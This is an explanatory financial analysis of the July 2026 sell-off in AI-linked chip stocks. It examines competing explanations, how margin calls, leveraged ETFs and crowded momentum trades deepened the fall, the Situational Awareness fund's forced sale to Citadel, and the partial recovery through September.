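A narrow miss could move the whole index because SK Hynix and Samsung made up more than half of it. Much of their value depended on how long the memory boom would last, so slightly slower growth at SK Hynix also raised doubts about Samsung's future sales. Euronews' *Shares slip as chip stocks come under heavy selling* (2026), published while the KOSPI was falling on Tuesday morning, attributed the selling to renewed concern about whether the AI boom could last. The two accounts are compatible because disappointing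 results from a memory maker would add to that concern.

Still, these results can't have started the fall, because the KOSPI had already lost a quarter of its value since mid-June. In the weeks before 16 July, it had fallen by 8.9%, 7.8% and 5.3% on single days. Investors were still interested in SK Hynix during that time. On 10 July its shares rose more than 10% on their first day of trading in the US, after the company raised $26.5 billion there by selling new shares.

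Samsung, by contrast, reported record revenue growth the same week and forecast that chip shortages would last until late 2027. Its shares recovered some of their losses. A small shortfall at one company doesn't seem enough to explain a national index falling by a sixth in two days, especially when its larger rival reported good news. Investors' use of borrowed money and of funds that multiply daily price moves made the reaction much bigger.

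### The Federal Reserve

Interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, influence the price of nearly every financial asset. On 29 July the Fed held its main rate at 3.5–3.75%. Three members of its rate-setting committee, the heads of the regional Reserve Banks of Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas, voted to raise it by a quarter of a percentage point, according to Central Banking's *Banknotes* (2026).

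The July rate decision was Kevin Warsh's second as Fed chair. He thinks the Fed should say less about its plans, and its statement after his first meeting, in June, had 132 words, down from 341 after his predecessor's last. In July he wouldn't say how ready the Fed was to raise rates. Some investors took this as a sign that it might let inflation go unchecked, and they sold US government bonds. Yields, the annual returns that buyers get at current bond prices, rose to their highest since 2007. Vontobel also blamed heavy government borrowing for the rise in long-term yields over the summer.

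Higher yields reduce what a future profit is worth today. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will pay about $46 now for $100 of profit in ten years' time. If safe bonds start paying 0.6 points more and the investor therefore demands 8.6%, the same profit is worth about $44, or 5% less. A profit due in one year loses only about half a percent. The ten-year Treasury yield had risen by about 0.6 points, from 3.97% before the war with Iran to 4.56% on 16 July. Higher yields also raise borrowing costs for hyperscalers, which by September accounted for a growing share of the bonds that large US companies were selling.

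These effects are real, but they look too small to explain the fall, and their timing mostly doesn't match it. Memory makers' shares cost only about 8 to 12 times a year's expected profit at the end of June, so buyers weren't paying mainly for profits in the distant future. On 1 July Warsh said that inflation risks had eased, and traders slightly reduced their bets on a rate rise. They reduced them further after weak jobs figures the next day. The SOX lost more than 11% over those two sessions, even though the news about interest rates should have helped it.

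Interest rates are a more plausible cause of the second stage of the fall. Oil prices rose in mid-July as tension between the US and Iran flared up again, and by 17 July futures prices implied a 52% chance of a rate rise in September. On 16 July the Bank of Korea raised rates for the first time since 2023, and AsiaOne named that as one reason for the KOSPI's 6.4% fall. In New York, however, the ten-year yield rose by only 0.01 percentage points that day, while Sandisk lost an eighth of its value.

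The Fed's meeting on 29 July may have unsettled some investors, but it can't have caused the fall, which was almost over by then. The SOX closed at its low that day and then jumped, in the same week that yields hit their highest level in almost two decades. In Seoul, the market had closed for Wednesday before the Fed announced its decision, so most of that week's losses had already happened.

### Which explanations hold up

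The best-supported explanation is that the shares had risen very fast and hardly any news was needed to set off selling. Such rises attract buyers who follow the trend, and those buyers have little reason to stay when it falters. Analysts told ABC News that the selling was mainly profit-taking. Vontobel put extremely crowded positions in chipmakers first on its list of causes, and the memory makers' especially large losses fit that account.

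Lewis Grant, a fund manager, acknowledged in Federated Hermes' *Weekly markets wrap up 30 July 2026* (2026) that this sort of account is easy to make up afterwards, but he pointed to a signal that investors could have seen beforehand. In the second quarter, the shares with the strongest recent gains had beaten the wider market by a near-record margin, and Grant said that sharp reversals tend to follow such extremes. The record withdrawals from chip funds in June also came before the fall. Crowding makes a market fragile, but it doesn't determine when prices will fall.

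Doubt about the growth of AI spending is the other well-supported cause. People cited it throughout the month, it fits the split between chipmakers and their customers, and prices rose when Microsoft and Amazon reassured investors. The report about Meta probably prompted doubtful investors to sell on 1 July, and SK Hynix's results probably did the same in Seoul at the end of the month. Rising interest-rate expectations may have made the second half of July worse.

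Broadcom's forecast, Micron's results and the Fed's July meeting are much less likely triggers, and people who blame them are mostly fitting well-known events to a fall that needed an explanation. Open models are somewhere in between, because they are a sensible reason for concern but nobody has tied them to a particular drop.

Crowding and doubts about spending are harder to disprove with a timeline than the other explanations, because neither depends on a single date. The case for them would be weaker if the fund withdrawals had begun only after 1 July, or if chip shares had kept falling after the cloud companies confirmed their plans.

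## How did borrowed money deepen the fall?

Borrowed money made the fall deeper and faster because it led investors to sell when they might have waited. Hedge funds had to meet their lenders' demands, funds that multiply daily market moves had to trade in the same direction as the market, and traders who had bought the same winning shares sold them at the same time. This was clearest in the last week of July, when Situational Awareness, a large hedge fund, sold most of its shares overnight. Chip shares had already been falling for five weeks by then.

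### Margin calls

Hedge funds that borrow to buy shares usually borrow from a prime broker, a bank unit that lends them money and shares and settles their trades. The shares a fund buys serve as collateral for the loan. If they lose too much value, the broker makes a margin call, telling the fund to add cash or sell assets.

Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and borrows $200 to buy $300 of shares. Its leverage is 3, the most its broker allows. The shares then fall 20%.

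| | Shares | Debt | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $300 | $200 | $100 | 3.0 |
| After a 20% fall | $240 | $200 | $40 | 6.0 |
| After selling $120 of shares | $120 | $80 | $40 | 3.0 |
| After a further 5% fall | $114 | $80 | $34 | 3.4 |
| After selling another $12 | $102 | $68 | $34 | 3.0 |

After the first fall, of 20%, the fund still owes $200, so only $40 of its $240 of shares belongs to it. With $40 it can hold $120 of shares at threefold leverage, so it has to sell the other $120, which is half of its remaining shares.

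Those sales may push the price down again, so the table includes a second round. It is small here, but if many funds hold the same shares and sell them at once, each round moves the price more. A nervous broker can also tighten its terms. If the broker allowed only twofold leverage after the 20% fall, the fund would have to sell $160 of shares instead of $120.

Selling also leaves the fund with a loss even if the price recovers. If the price returned to its starting level after the first sale, a fund that had kept all its shares would have its $100 again, but this one would have only $70.

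By the same arithmetic, after a 20% rise the fund would have $160 of its own money and would need to buy another $120 of shares to keep its leverage at 3. Funds that borrowed this way would therefore have added to the rally before June.

Nobody publishes a count of margin calls, so most of the evidence for July is indirect. Early in the month, the FPC noted that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Technology shares worldwide then had their heaviest selling in more than five years, according to 鲍's article *“黑色7月”以“两连涨”收尾，“AI交易”见底了吗？* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. This evidence doesn't separate forced sales from voluntary ones, or sales by hedge funds from those by other investors.

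### Leveraged ETFs

A leveraged ETF aims to return a multiple of an asset's daily move. If an index falls 1%, a double-return fund on it should fall 2%. To do this, the fund has to begin each day with exposure worth twice its assets. Any move in the index changes that ratio, so the fund trades to restore it, usually near the market close.

Take a double-return fund with $10 billion. It needs $20 billion of shares, or of derivatives that behave like them. If the index falls 10%:

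1. The fund's exposure shrinks to $18 billion.
2. The fund has lost $2 billion, so its assets are now $8 billion.
3. Twice $8 billion is $16 billion, so it has $2 billion too much exposure.
4. It sells $2 billion.

In general, let L be the multiple, r the day's return and A the fund's assets that morning. By the end of the day, the fund's exposure is LA(1 + r) and its assets are A(1 + Lr). It needs exposure of L times its new assets, or LA(1 + Lr), so it must trade the difference, L(L − 1)rA, buying if this is positive and selling if it is negative.

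The same formula gives the $120 of sales by the hedge fund in the margin-call example (3 × 2 × 20% × $100). A leveraged ETF has to adjust every day, but a hedge fund may be able to wait, negotiate or find cash elsewhere.

Inverse funds, which rise when an asset falls, have a negative multiple but trade in the same direction as the other funds. After a fall they have more assets, so they must increase their bets against the market to match.

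| Fund with $10 billion | Multiple (L) | Must sell after a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Double return | 2 | $2 billion |
| Triple return | 3 | $6 billion |
| Inverse | −1 | $2 billion |
| Double inverse | −2 | $6 billion |

Bao reports that assets in leveraged ETFs on South Korean shares fell from a peak of $53 billion in June to about $15 billion, a drop of more than 70%. US-listed leveraged and inverse ETFs had slightly less than $150 billion on 30 July, down nearly $60 billion, or more than a quarter, from their June high.

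These falls include losses from falling prices as well as any withdrawals by investors. A fund that doubled the KOSPI's daily moves would have lost a little over 60% between mid-June and the low on 30 July, when the index itself was down 38%. If all the Korean funds worked this way, falling prices alone would have taken them from $53 billion to about $20 billion. Withdrawals and funds tied to single shares, such as SK Hynix, may each account for some of the rest of the fall.

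But the funds would have sold heavily even if no investors had left. A double-return fund must sell as much each day as it has just lost, as in the $10 billion example, so a loss of $33 billion implies about $33 billion of net selling over the six weeks. On the same assumptions, the funds would have had around $29 billion just before 28 July, when the KOSPI fell 10.8%, and would have had to sell about $6 billion that day.

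These rough estimates don't measure how far the sales moved prices, which depends on how many buyers there were near the close. But they help explain how a narrow miss by SK Hynix could lead to such a large fall in the index. They also help explain the rebound, because the same funds must buy after a rise. With $15 billion of assets, they would have needed to buy about $5 billion during the 17.9% jump on 31 July.

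Investors in these funds did worse than they might have expected. The KOSPI lost 2.4% over the last four trading days of July, but a fund that doubled each day's move would have lost almost 9%. It would have cut its exposure after each fall, so it would have had less invested when the market jumped.

Leveraged funds are small relative to the US stock market, according to International Business Times UK's *Andrew Bailey Warns G20* (2026). The US total for these funds also includes funds tied to many assets other than chip shares. The case that leveraged ETFs worsened the July fall is therefore much stronger for Seoul than for New York.

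### Crowded momentum trades

A momentum trade means buying what has recently risen and selling what has recently fallen. Hedge funds often sell short, borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less before they return it. In the first half of 2026 the winners were mostly chipmakers and other hardware companies, and the losers included software companies. Many funds therefore held similar shares and had bet against similar ones.

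Suppose a fund with $50 of its own money owns $100 of chip shares and has sold $100 of software shares short. Its positions add up to $200, four times its own money. If chip shares fall 10% and software shares rise 5%, the fund loses $10 on the first and $5 on the second, leaving $35 of its own money. Its positions now add up to $195, more than five times that amount.

To bring its positions back to four times its capital, the fund must cut them to $140. If it wants to keep the two sides equal, it sells $20 of chip shares and buys back $35 of software shares. These trades push chip shares down further and software shares up further, so every other fund with the same positions loses money and comes under the same pressure to cut them.

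An unwinding like this can happen while the wider market hardly moves, which is roughly what happened in the last week of July. 鲍 reports that the S&P 500 moved by less than 1% a day on average that week, while Goldman Sachs' main momentum index moved by nearly 10% a day. Momentum strategies had their worst four-day fall and then their biggest one-day gain since 2020. A more volatile Goldman basket of momentum shares had its worst month since November 2000, during the dot-com bust.

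As AI shares fell in July, several software shares that funds had sold short rose, and shares in cheap, profitable and steady companies recovered after a long spell of doing badly. Versions of the S&P 500 that leave out AI companies or favour less volatile shares reached record highs in the last week of the month.

Investors began unwinding momentum trades well before that. By 8 July, 华尔街见闻 was reporting that Goldman's trading desk had not seen such fierce selling of momentum shares since 2020. It said the traders did not yet see panic and thought individual investors were giving the market most of its support. On 24 July the site reported that the most crowded shares had lost 25% in a month.

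None of this proves that borrowing caused the losses. A momentum basket is a list of shares, so it would also have lost heavily that month if investors had decided that chipmakers were too expensive and software companies too cheap. Wai Lee, who heads research on systematic share strategies at the fund manager Allspring, thought the fall looked more like a rotation between kinds of shares than a crash. The size of the swings in both directions is better evidence of forced trading, because investors don't usually change their estimate of a company's value by 10% one day and reverse it the next.

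### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher in his mid-20s, became well known in 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI would match human abilities within a few years. He started a hedge fund of the same name that year. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. By October 2025 the fund had $1.5 billion, according to Goldman (2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*).

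The fund bet that AI would need far more physical equipment than most investors expected. Early in 2026 its bets included power companies and Bitcoin miners (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). By July its listed holdings included the memory makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and the AI cloud company Nebius (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*). It also owned a stake in Anthropic, then still a private company.

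Most of the fund's growth came from its investments. Its main US fund had raised about $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March 2026, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a blog that compiles official filings. But the fund's disclosed US holdings grew from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later. They reached $13.68 billion at the end of March 2026, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026).

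A 13F is the quarterly list of holdings that large investment managers must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The $13.68 billion in this filing is easy to misread because $8.46 billion of it was put options on chip companies. Put options gain value when a share falls, and a 13F counts them at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually much more than the options cost. The filing also omits short sales, shares held only on foreign exchanges, and loans, so outsiders could see many of the fund's bets but not how much it had borrowed.

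The fund gained 439% after fees in the six months to the end of June, according to an investor letter reported by the Financial Times and cited in SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). News of the gain came out on 24 July, six days before the fund sold most of its shares.

#### How large and how leveraged was it?

Published figures for the fund's size don't agree. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote that it had amassed well over $20 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, put its peak at $45 billion of capital and, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that about $10 billion was left after the sale. Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters reported that Aschenbrenner told investors the portfolio had lost 67% in July. If $10 billion was the remaining third, the fund had about $30 billion of its own money at the start of July. The $45 billion figure makes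 more sense if it includes assets bought with loans.

Accounts of its borrowing are also muddled. Roytburg wrote that the fund was leveraged three to four times, "borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital", but those are different amounts. A fund with fourfold leverage borrows $3 for each dollar of its own, and a 25% fall in its holdings wipes out its capital. If it borrows $4, its leverage is fivefold and a 20% fall wipes it out. Sandisk lost almost half its value in July, so the fund would probably not have survived if it had begun the month with that much leverage on everything it owned.

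The reported leverage may describe the listed shares shortly before the sale. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are a reconstruction that fits most of the published numbers.

| | Start of July | Just before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| Debt | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Own money | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Leverage | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Leverage without the Anthropic stake | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

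The last row assumes that the Anthropic stake was worth about $5 billion throughout, a Financial Times figure cited in another 华尔街见闻 article. On these numbers, the fund started with fairly modest leverage, which then rose because prices fell. The reconstruction leaves out short positions, earlier sales and investors' deposits and withdrawals. It also works only if the listed holdings lost half their value, which is more than most chip shares lost, so the fund may well have started July with more debt.

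#### The last week of July

Aschenbrenner wrote that it "gradually" became harder to keep the portfolio within its risk limits as prices moved against the fund and buyers became scarce. Extreme moves in its main holdings over the final week worsened the losses. Banks asked for more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Fortune put these forced sales at billions of dollars.

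Rivals made things harder for the fund by working out what it owned and selling those shares short, expecting that it would have to sell, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Roytburg. Working out the holdings wasn't difficult, because the fund's quarterly filings were public and a web app tracked the positions, as Blockworks' *Friday Charts* pointed out. The filings were months old by then, but the fund's main themes were publicly known. Aschenbrenner told investors that shares publicly associated with the fund had suffered, and compared the process to a bank run.

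By Wednesday 29 July he was also trying to sell private holdings. Bloomberg reported that he approached the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks about several stakes, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but no deal followed. Selling a stake in a private company normally takes more time than the fund had.

Citadel, a hedge fund with about $71 billion of assets, had heard that a firm was in trouble. Its executives had contacted Aschenbrenner's fund by Wednesday morning, and Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, personally spoke to Aschenbrenner, according to *Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. Griffin and several senior colleagues spent the night working out what Aschenbrenner's fund owned and how easily they could sell it. Millennium, another large hedge fund, also bid. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, two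 of the main brokers for Aschenbrenner's fund, coordinated the sale.

Before the US market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of the listed portfolio at more than 10% below market value. The Financial Times put the shares sold at about $16 billion, so the discount cost the fund roughly $1.6 billion or more. Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay his lenders.

Early accounts differ on what the fund sold. CNBC reported that it had sold its entire listed portfolio, including its short positions, while Zuckerman and colleagues wrote that Citadel bought only the part financed with borrowed money. The second account is more likely, because the Financial Times reported that the fund kept some listed shares.

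#### What happened to the fund and its shares

The fund survived, and even after July it was up 80% for the year. Its 439% gain through June had turned $100 into $539, and July's 67% loss left about $178. But someone who invested $100 at the end of June had only $33 a month later.

Aschenbrenner took responsibility for the losses and told investors that the fund would no longer finance its positions with bank loans, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown*. The fund lost 65% over the whole third quarter, Hedgeweek later reported, so it must have gained about 6% in August and September together. In August the SEC sent subpoenas to several large banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) noted in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that such an inquiry can end without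 action. The fund said it would cooperate fully.

By 24 August, Citadel had sold 80% of the portfolio at a large profit, according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026). Reuters couldn't establish how large the profit was. Some of it came from the discount and some from the recovery in prices, which Situational Awareness missed on the shares it had sold.

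### How much of the fall does one fund explain?

More than half of the SOX's net loss for July came on the 1st and 2nd, four weeks before the fund's emergency sale. The fund's collapse therefore can't have triggered the whole month's turmoil, though 鲍's description of it as the direct trigger may be fair for the last few days of July.

The KOSPI fell about 3,470 points between its close on 18 June and its low on 30 July, and two-thirds of that fall came before 28 July. Even if Situational Awareness had caused the entire drop from 28 to 30 July, it would explain only a third of the total. That is a rough upper limit, because SK Hynix's results and the leveraged ETFs make it very unlikely that it caused the whole drop. The index recovered most of that third on 31 July.

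The fund may have been selling earlier in July, since it was losing money for most of the month, but nobody has published the dates of its sales. Its holdings were small compared with the market's losses. The $16 billion of shares it sold in the final deal equals 0.7% of the $2.2 trillion that the SOX's companies lost in July. Sales can reduce a company's market value by far more than the amount sold, because the latest price applies to every share. Still, to explain a tenth of the SOX's loss, each dollar of shares sold in that deal would have had to reduce market value by about $14.

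That comparison makes the theory look stronger than it is. The shares went to Citadel in a private deal and didn't reach the open market before the low. Citadel sold most of them over the following weeks, while prices were recovering. Only the fund's earlier sales, and other traders' bets that more would follow, could have pushed prices down in July.

The rebound is the best evidence that the fund mattered. Shares in its portfolio rose on Thursday after news of the deal. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, written for the broker Interactive Brokers, argued that the rally made sense because a forced seller had left the market. Traders who had been selling ahead of the fund no longer had a reason to, and some would have needed to buy shares back. However, Microsoft's strong results came at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rally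 in chip shares.

Situational Awareness probably made the last days of the fall worse for memory makers and smaller AI companies, and the fund's rescue probably helped end the fall. The Korean leveraged ETFs got less attention, but on the estimates above, their sales may have been about twice the size of the fund's final deal, and they sold in the open market while prices were falling.

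## How far had markets recovered by late September?

The S&P 500 was back at a record high in the first week of August. Chipmakers had much more to recover, and in September the SOX was probably still well below its June high. Share-picking hedge funds had unusually little leverage in early August, but by November the Bank of England was again describing heavy borrowing by hedge funds.

### The rebound of 30 and 31 July

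The SOX rose 8.19% on Thursday 30 July, according to *美股存储巨头，全线大涨，微软市值猛增3万亿元* (2026), an article in the Chinese securities newspaper 中国证券报. It gained 8.3% over Thursday and Friday together, so it hardly moved on Friday. The rebound in New York must therefore have come from things investors knew by Thursday afternoon.

Microsoft's results were one reason chip shares rebounded. 樊 (2026) reported in *暴力反弹来！微软“救市”半导体，闪迪暴涨26%，亚马逊云业务强劲盘后拉升，苹果放榜后跌超6%* that the company had spent 70% more on capital expenditure in the latest quarter than a year earlier, but expected positive free cash flow in its new fiscal year. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company pays for its operations and investments. A week earlier, signs of strained cash flow at Alphabet and Tesla had set off selling of AI-linked shares. Chipmakers' investors now heard that one of the biggest customers was still spending heavily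 and could afford to continue. Meta's free cash flow had fallen 91%, and its shares dropped the same day Microsoft's soared.

Microsoft's market value rose by about $450 billion that day, according to both 中国证券报 and 金融界's *隔夜美股* (2026), so the $550 billion given in *AI牛市最糟糕的时候过去了吗？* is probably too high. 金融界 described the gain as the largest one-day increase in value for any single share.

But Microsoft can't be the whole explanation. Nvidia probably benefits more than any other chipmaker when a cloud company keeps spending, yet its shares rose only a little over 2%. Sandisk rose nearly 26%, Micron more than 18%, SK Hynix's US-traded shares more than 17%, AMD over 13% and Intel over 11%. The memory makers had fallen furthest in July, and Situational Awareness had owned two of them. These gains fit the end of forced selling, since Citadel had bought most of the fund's listed shares before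 the market opened that morning. 鲍 wrote that the downward spiral paused only when Citadel bought them.

Inflation news helped too, but less clearly. The price index that the Fed watches most closely fell 0.1% in June, and futures prices implied a 59% chance of a September rate rise, down from 82% a week earlier. Yet the yield on 30-year US government bonds rose to 5.206% that day, its highest in 19 years. If lower borrowing costs had been driving the rally, long-term yields should have fallen.

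Amazon reported after the New York close on Thursday, too late to explain the SOX's jump but before the Korean market opened on Friday. Revenue at its cloud business had grown 37% to $42.2 billion, against the $40.6 billion that analysts expected, and customers had signed contracts for another $496 billion of services. Apple's results also came out before the Korean market opened. The company expected its memory costs to rise again the next quarter and its supply shortages to get significantly worse, which was bad for Apple but good for memory makers.

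These time differences help explain why the KOSPI rebounded so sharply. Seoul had closed on Thursday, with the index down 1.2%, before New York opened. On Friday, investors in Seoul reacted to the Citadel deal, Microsoft's results and the rally in US chip shares, as well as fresh news from Amazon and Apple. The index was up 18.5% at one point, before Korea's leveraged ETFs had to buy near the close.

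Investors in the wider US market calmed down quickly. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month, fell to 15.99 from above 20 earlier in the week.

### Who was buying?

Much of the first buying came from investors closing bets on falling prices. Goldman Sachs, a prime broker to many hedge funds, found that the week of the rebound brought the largest short squeeze since November 2020. 赵 reported the bank's data on 10 August in *迅速切换！历史性“逼空周”之后，对冲基金又转向做空*.

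A short squeeze happens when rising prices make short sellers buy. Suppose a trader borrowed $100 of Sandisk shares and sold them at Wednesday's close. Buying them back to return them at Thursday's close would have cost about $126, a loss of about $26. Many traders in that position buy the shares back, or their brokers make them. Their purchases push the price up further, which puts the remaining short sellers under the same pressure.

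Short sellers who buy back shares may still think the shares are too expensive, and their buying stops once they have closed their positions. A rally made up of such purchases is therefore poor evidence of whether investors have regained confidence in AI spending. It does show that some short sellers thought July's selling had gone too far.

Goldman's figures for the next two weeks give a better idea of what investors thought once the squeeze had ended.

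| Week | Hedge funds' trading in US shares | Main trades |
|---|---|---|
| To 31 July | Largest short squeeze since November 2020 | Closing short positions |
| 3–7 August | Net selling | New bets against indices and ETFs, which outweighed purchases of them by 2.2 to 1 |
| 10–14 August | Net buying every day, at the second-fastest pace in a year | New purchases of single companies' shares, which outweighed short covering by 7.6 to 1 |

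The figures in the last row come from 董's *对冲基金连续五日扫货美股，科技板块逼空行情主导年内第二快买入潮*. By mid-August, hedge funds were choosing to own more shares. In software, many were still closing bets against shares, partly because of takeover news about Workday, which makes software for personnel departments. In chips, they mostly bought shares outright, after Sandisk gave investors an encouraging report on the storage business.

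Hedge funds quickly returned to short selling in between, which is a reason not to read too much into any one week. Goldman's data also cover only its own hedge fund clients, and pension funds, individual investors and companies buying back their own shares affect prices too.

### The arithmetic of recovery

After a fall, a market has to rise by a larger percentage to get back to where it was, as the KOSPI's last week of July showed. If the fall is d, written as a fraction, the rise needed is d ÷ (1 − d). A 23% fall leaves 77 of every 100, so the rise needed is 23 ÷ 77, or about 30%.

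| Fall | Rise needed to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 3.3% | Nasdaq over July |
| 23% | 30% | SOX, from its record to the end of July |
| 27% | 37% | KOSPI, from 18 June to the end of July |
| 37% | 59% | KOSPI near its low |
| 50% | 100% | Sandisk over July, roughly |

The gap between a percentage fall and the percentage rise needed to recover from it is small for small falls but grows quickly for larger ones. Sandisk's percentage loss in July was about 15 times the Nasdaq's, but the rise it needed to recover was about 30 times the rise the Nasdaq needed.

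In its record jump, the KOSPI recovered only 29% of the points it had lost since 18 June. The SOX recovered about a fifth of its fall in its two-day rally.

The FPC met on 25 September, eight weeks after 31 July. To return to its record by then, the SOX would have had to rise by an average of 3.3% a week. The KOSPI would have needed about 4% a week to return to its 18 June close. Such gains were possible in 2026, since the SOX had risen about 5% a week during the second quarter, but they would have required another rally close in speed to the one that had just collapsed.

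### Which indices passed their June highs?

The S&P 500 recovered easily. It closed at 7,437.63 on 30 July, and between 3 and 7 August it set its 26th record high of the year, according to 赵. The immediate reason was a US jobs report much weaker than economists had expected, which cut the chance of a September rate rise to about 40%. On 14 August US shares were still close to their highs.

The S&P 500 could reach that record without a recovery in chip shares because it had lost little in July and many of its other shares were rising. In the same week, Micron and AMD fell while an index of software shares gained about 3%. Atlassian, which makes project-planning software, rose 30%.

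The Nasdaq rose 2.8% on 30 July to close at 25,122.18, ending six straight daily losses, but it finished the month 3.2% below its end-June level. It had also fallen in June, so it needed to rise by more than 3.3% to regain that month's high. That was a modest rise by the standards of 2026, and the KOSPI needed a much larger one. The Korean index began August at 6,595.45, almost 2,500 points below its 18 June close.

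One September note to investors put the SOX's total return since the start of the year at 66%, including dividends, which add very little for chipmakers. Despite that gain, the index's history suggests that investors had not forgotten the July fall.

1. Set the SOX at 100 at the end of March. Its 87.8% gain in the second quarter took it to about 188 at the end of June.
2. The July fall of 21% brought it down to about 148.
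3. The end of July was 23% below the record, so the record was about 193.
4. If the index had been flat in the first quarter, it also started the year at 100. A 66% gain would then put it at 166 in September, or 14% below the record.

How much of a recovery the September figure of 66% implies depends on the SOX's first quarter. If the index gained about 12% that quarter, it was already up 66% for the year on 31 July and had not recovered since. It would have been back at its record only if it had lost about 14% in the first quarter. The 66% figure is therefore believable, but the index had more likely recovered part of its fall than all of it. Notes published in September also often use prices from the end of August, so the figure may not show where the index stood late in the month.

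Situational Awareness gained only about 6% over August and September, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Even though the fund no longer borrowed and had part of its money in Anthropic, that would be a small gain for an AI fund if chip shares had risen by 30%.

AI-linked shares were still not cheap. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's Governor, told the BBC on 1 October that everybody in AI was "currently priced to be a winner" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

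### Did the same shares lead again?

AI shares did not recover at first. JPMorgan's strategists wrote on 31 July that investors could keep moving out of the year's biggest winners, and trading the next week was consistent with that. Hedge funds were net sellers of technology shares and bought financial companies for a fourth week in a row, while popular chip shares struggled even as the S&P 500 set a record.

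The old favourites returned the following week, when technology drew more hedge fund money than any other sector. Goldman measured how much of its clients' net exposure, meaning their holdings minus their short positions, was in each industry:

| | Start of 2026 | Extreme during the year | Mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers | 6.8% | 14.1% (high) | 10.4% |
| Software | 7.0% | 1.3% (low) | 4.5% |

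By then, hedge funds had reversed about half of the increase in their chip exposure and a little over half of the cut in their software exposure. Even after July's fall they still preferred chips by a wide margin, whereas at the start of the year they had held slightly more software. Some of these changes reflect share prices rather than trades, because a holding becomes a smaller part of a portfolio when its shares fall.

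Over August as a whole, fewer hedge funds held Amazon, Tesla, Meta, Alphabet and Apple, and more bet against Amazon, Alphabet and Apple, according to *Debt-Financed AI Buildout Reshapes Hedge Fund Positioning in August* (2026), a press release on fund positions. These changes and the mid-August chip purchases resemble the trade from the first half of the year, when investors favoured companies that received AI spending over those that paid for it.

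### Did investors borrow again?

Leverage in the stock market was very high before the fall. In its opening remarks for July, the Bank of England (2026) reported record prime brokerage balances. Banks had lent more against shares and provided hedge funds with more leverage through derivatives.

A month later, US long/short funds, which buy some shares and bet against others, looked much more cautious. Goldman reported that their gross leverage fell 3.9 percentage points in the first week of August, to 204.2%. It had been lower only about 6% of the time over the previous year.

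Gross leverage is a fund's holdings plus its short positions, as a percentage of its own money. Net leverage is the holdings minus the short positions, also as a percentage of the fund's own money, and it stood at 53.6%. For every $100 of their own, these funds therefore had about $129 of shares and $75 of short positions. A week earlier they had about $130 and $78, so they had cut both slightly, with the larger cut in short positions.

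Because the funds had little leverage by recent standards, a fall in prices would have forced fewer sales than in July. But they were betting unusually heavily on rising prices. Their ratio of holdings to short positions, about 1.7 to 1, was in the 97th percentile for the year, so a general fall in the market would still have hurt them.

There is less reason to think that this caution lasted. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) of a meeting on 19 November described "significant prime brokerage borrowing" by hedge funds, with leveraged funds and individual investors still exposed to AI shares. These shares had fallen sharply again after the US midterm elections that month. Some hedge funds had made the fall worse by cutting their leverage, so they must have been leveraged beforehand.

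The November evidence doesn't show when the borrowing came back, or whether it ever went away at most funds. Goldman's ratio could fall while total loans stayed large. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and $100 of loans, and its own money grows to $150 and its loans to $120. Its holdings fall from 2 times its own money to 1.8 times, but it owes its broker $20 more. Long/short funds are also only one kind of borrower.

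South Korea's leveraged ETFs were smaller after July, so they would have had to sell less in another fall. But the November Record still cited recent swings in South Korean shares as evidence that such funds can make falls worse.

AI companies had meanwhile kept borrowing. By early September they and related businesses had issued about $450 billion of debt worldwide in 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Bank of England figures that Dina reported. Unlike a hedge fund's loans, company debt doesn't expose shareholders to margin calls, but it has to be repaid even if the data centres earn less than their owners expect. Much of it had been issued since investors last doubted that the data centres would earn that much.

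## What did the Bank say before and after the fall?

The FPC had been warning about the price of AI-linked shares for nine months before they fell in July. It was right about how borrowing and crowded positions would make a fall worse, but it did not predict when one would come or how large it would be. In September it thought the danger had grown since June, mainly because higher interest rates made it more likely that several weak parts of the financial system would fail together.

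| Committee meeting | Main new worry | Judgement of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | A few technology companies dominated US share indices | A sharp market correction had become more likely |
| 27 March 2026 | War in the Middle East | Several weak points were more likely to give way at once |
| 26 June 2026 | Borrowing to buy shares | More likely than in December |
| 25 September 2026 | Government bond yields at levels last seen in 2008 | More likely than in June |

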